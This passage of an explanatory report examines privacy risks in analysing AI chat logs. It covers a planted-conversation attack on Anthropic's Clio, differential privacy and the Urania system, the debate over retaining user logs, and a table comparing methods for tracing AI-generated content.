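They tried this on 100 invented medical chats, mixing each one separately with 1,000 real conversations from a public collection. With Claude models running Clio, the best version of the attack found the disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for an educated guess. A cautious version that answered only when it found a match did so in 17% of cases and was always right. With the open-weight Qwen models, this version answered in 65% of cases and was almost always right.

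The attack gets harder as the collection grows. With 100,000 conversations and Claude models, the cautious version succeeded for only 2% of targets, even though the attacker knew five symptoms. But in tests across four families of models, Clio's final privacy check flagged none of the 163 groups that had revealed a disease.

Anthropic commissioned a privacy lab at Imperial College London to try to identify people from the summaries that Anthropic was about to publish. The lab had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits. It identified nobody, but it linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

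Anthropic considers planted chats impractical because it reveals a study's dates only afterwards and randomly samples from a very large number of conversations. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance.

Random sampling still protects any one person well. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, the attacker has to plant about 49,000 chats to get 49 into the sample, and the target's own chat has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being there. An attacker willing to expose anyone has better odds. Raising the minimum group size helps against accidental leaks, but a determined attacker can plant more chats.

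### Differential privacy and rare misuse

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead of relying on a model to notice private details. Take two collections of conversations, x and x′, that differ by a single conversation. A method M that publishes results from a collection is differentially private if, for any set of possible results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Smaller values of ε give stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If ε = 1 and δ = 0, adding one person's conversation can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely, so someone who reads the results can learn little about whether that conversation was in the collection.

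To publish a count this way, a company can add random noise from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve centred on zero, with a scale of 1/ε. With ε = 1, the noise is between −3 and 3 about 95% of the time. If 4,000 conversations are about tax returns, the published figure will probably be between 3,997 and 4,003, which is almost exact. If two are about releasing a pathogen, the figure will probably be between −1 and 5, so a reader can't tell whether anyone asked about the pathogen.

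Listing many topics makes this problem worse. If 10,000 other topics have no conversations at all, noise alone will give about 680 of them a figure of 2 or more. A company can avoid these false signals by publishing only large counts, but then the two pathogen conversations won't appear. The guarantee also covers only a single conversation, so protecting someone who contributes up to 50 conversations on a topic requires 50 times as much noise. Even then, the tax figure would be accurate to within about 4%.

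*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a differentially private system similar to Clio and measures how many of the topics found by a non-private version the system also captures. The score was 0.72 at the loosest privacy setting and 0.08 at the strictest, while the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strictest setting had a total ε of at least 4, which allows one record to change the probability of an output by a factor of 55, compared with 2.7 at ε = 1. At the loosest setting the factor is about nine million, so the formal guarantee provides very little protection.

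An AI judge preferred the summaries that remained under differential privacy to the non-private versions in 62% to 70% of comparisons, although it gave both kinds very low marks when it scored them separately. Differential privacy therefore suits a public report on common uses of AI, but a search for rare misuse needs access to individual conversations.

Outside researchers could get such access in a secure research room, a locked system where approved people can read records but take out only results that have been checked. The arrangement in the New York Times case is similar, since OpenAI restricts what the other side can copy or print. Mistakes would be easier to catch than in Anthropic's pilot, where nobody could read the conversations, but strangers would be reading people's chats.

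### The case for more tracing and the case for less

Stein and colleagues argue that governments and the public know so little about how people use AI that harms could spread unaddressed. They acknowledge that users expect privacy, and suggest using volunteered data or anonymised analysis. Anthropic similarly warns that sharing no data would leave the world "navigating this technological change blind". Volunteered data can help show ordinary use, but scammers and propagandists are unlikely to volunteer theirs.

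Annamalai and colleagues believe that informal protections will keep failing, however many a company combines, and only formal guarantees are adequate. OpenAI called the demand to keep every chat "sweeping and unnecessary" and said it broke the company's promises to its users. OpenAI also had a legal interest in withholding the chats from its opponents, but its objection still applies to users who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. People who fear someone will read their chats may also stop asking about an illness or a crime they have witnessed.

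Much of this disagreement is about logs, but many questions can be answered without them. Estimating the AI share of the web or of scientific papers requires only public text. Investigators need private chats mainly to find out who is behind a particular output and what they intended. For that, searching a few suspicious accounts is easier to justify than keeping everyone's deleted conversations. The table compares the methods, using the five stages from generation to harm or benefit.

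| Method | What it covers | Who can run it | Typical error | Personal data needed | Furthest stage it usually reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks | Marked output from participating companies | The companies and approved researchers; anyone, for single images, videos or recordings | Misses 20–61% of 200-token texts at a 1% false positive rate; under 1% of images in Google's own test | None, unless the mark contains a user number | Publication |
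| Signed metadata | Files that still have their record | Anyone with the file | Often lost before or during upload | Time and tool; sometimes identity, device or place | Publication |
| Platform records | Posts on one platform | The platform; outside researchers for some data | Labels missed 39% of AI posts in the latest upload test | Accounts, views and logins | Viewing |
| Leftover traces | Text and code with accidental or deliberate signs of AI | Anyone who can search the material | Few false alarms for the clearest signs, but misses most AI use | Often an author's name or commit history | Publication; for code, sometimes a confirmed flaw |
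| Classifiers | Text of sufficient length, from almost any model | Anyone, though the best are commercial | The best wrongly flag under 1% and miss about 2% of longer texts; much worse on short or edited ones | The text, often with a named author | Publication |
| Word statistics | Whole collections with an earlier baseline | Anyone with the text | Within 2.4 points in tests on known mixtures; possibly much more if human writing changes | None beyond the text | Publication |
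| Provider logs | One company's users | The company | Exact text while the log exists, but usually no record of what happened next | Private chats and account details | Generation; publication if investigators find a match; action if an AI agent acts directly |
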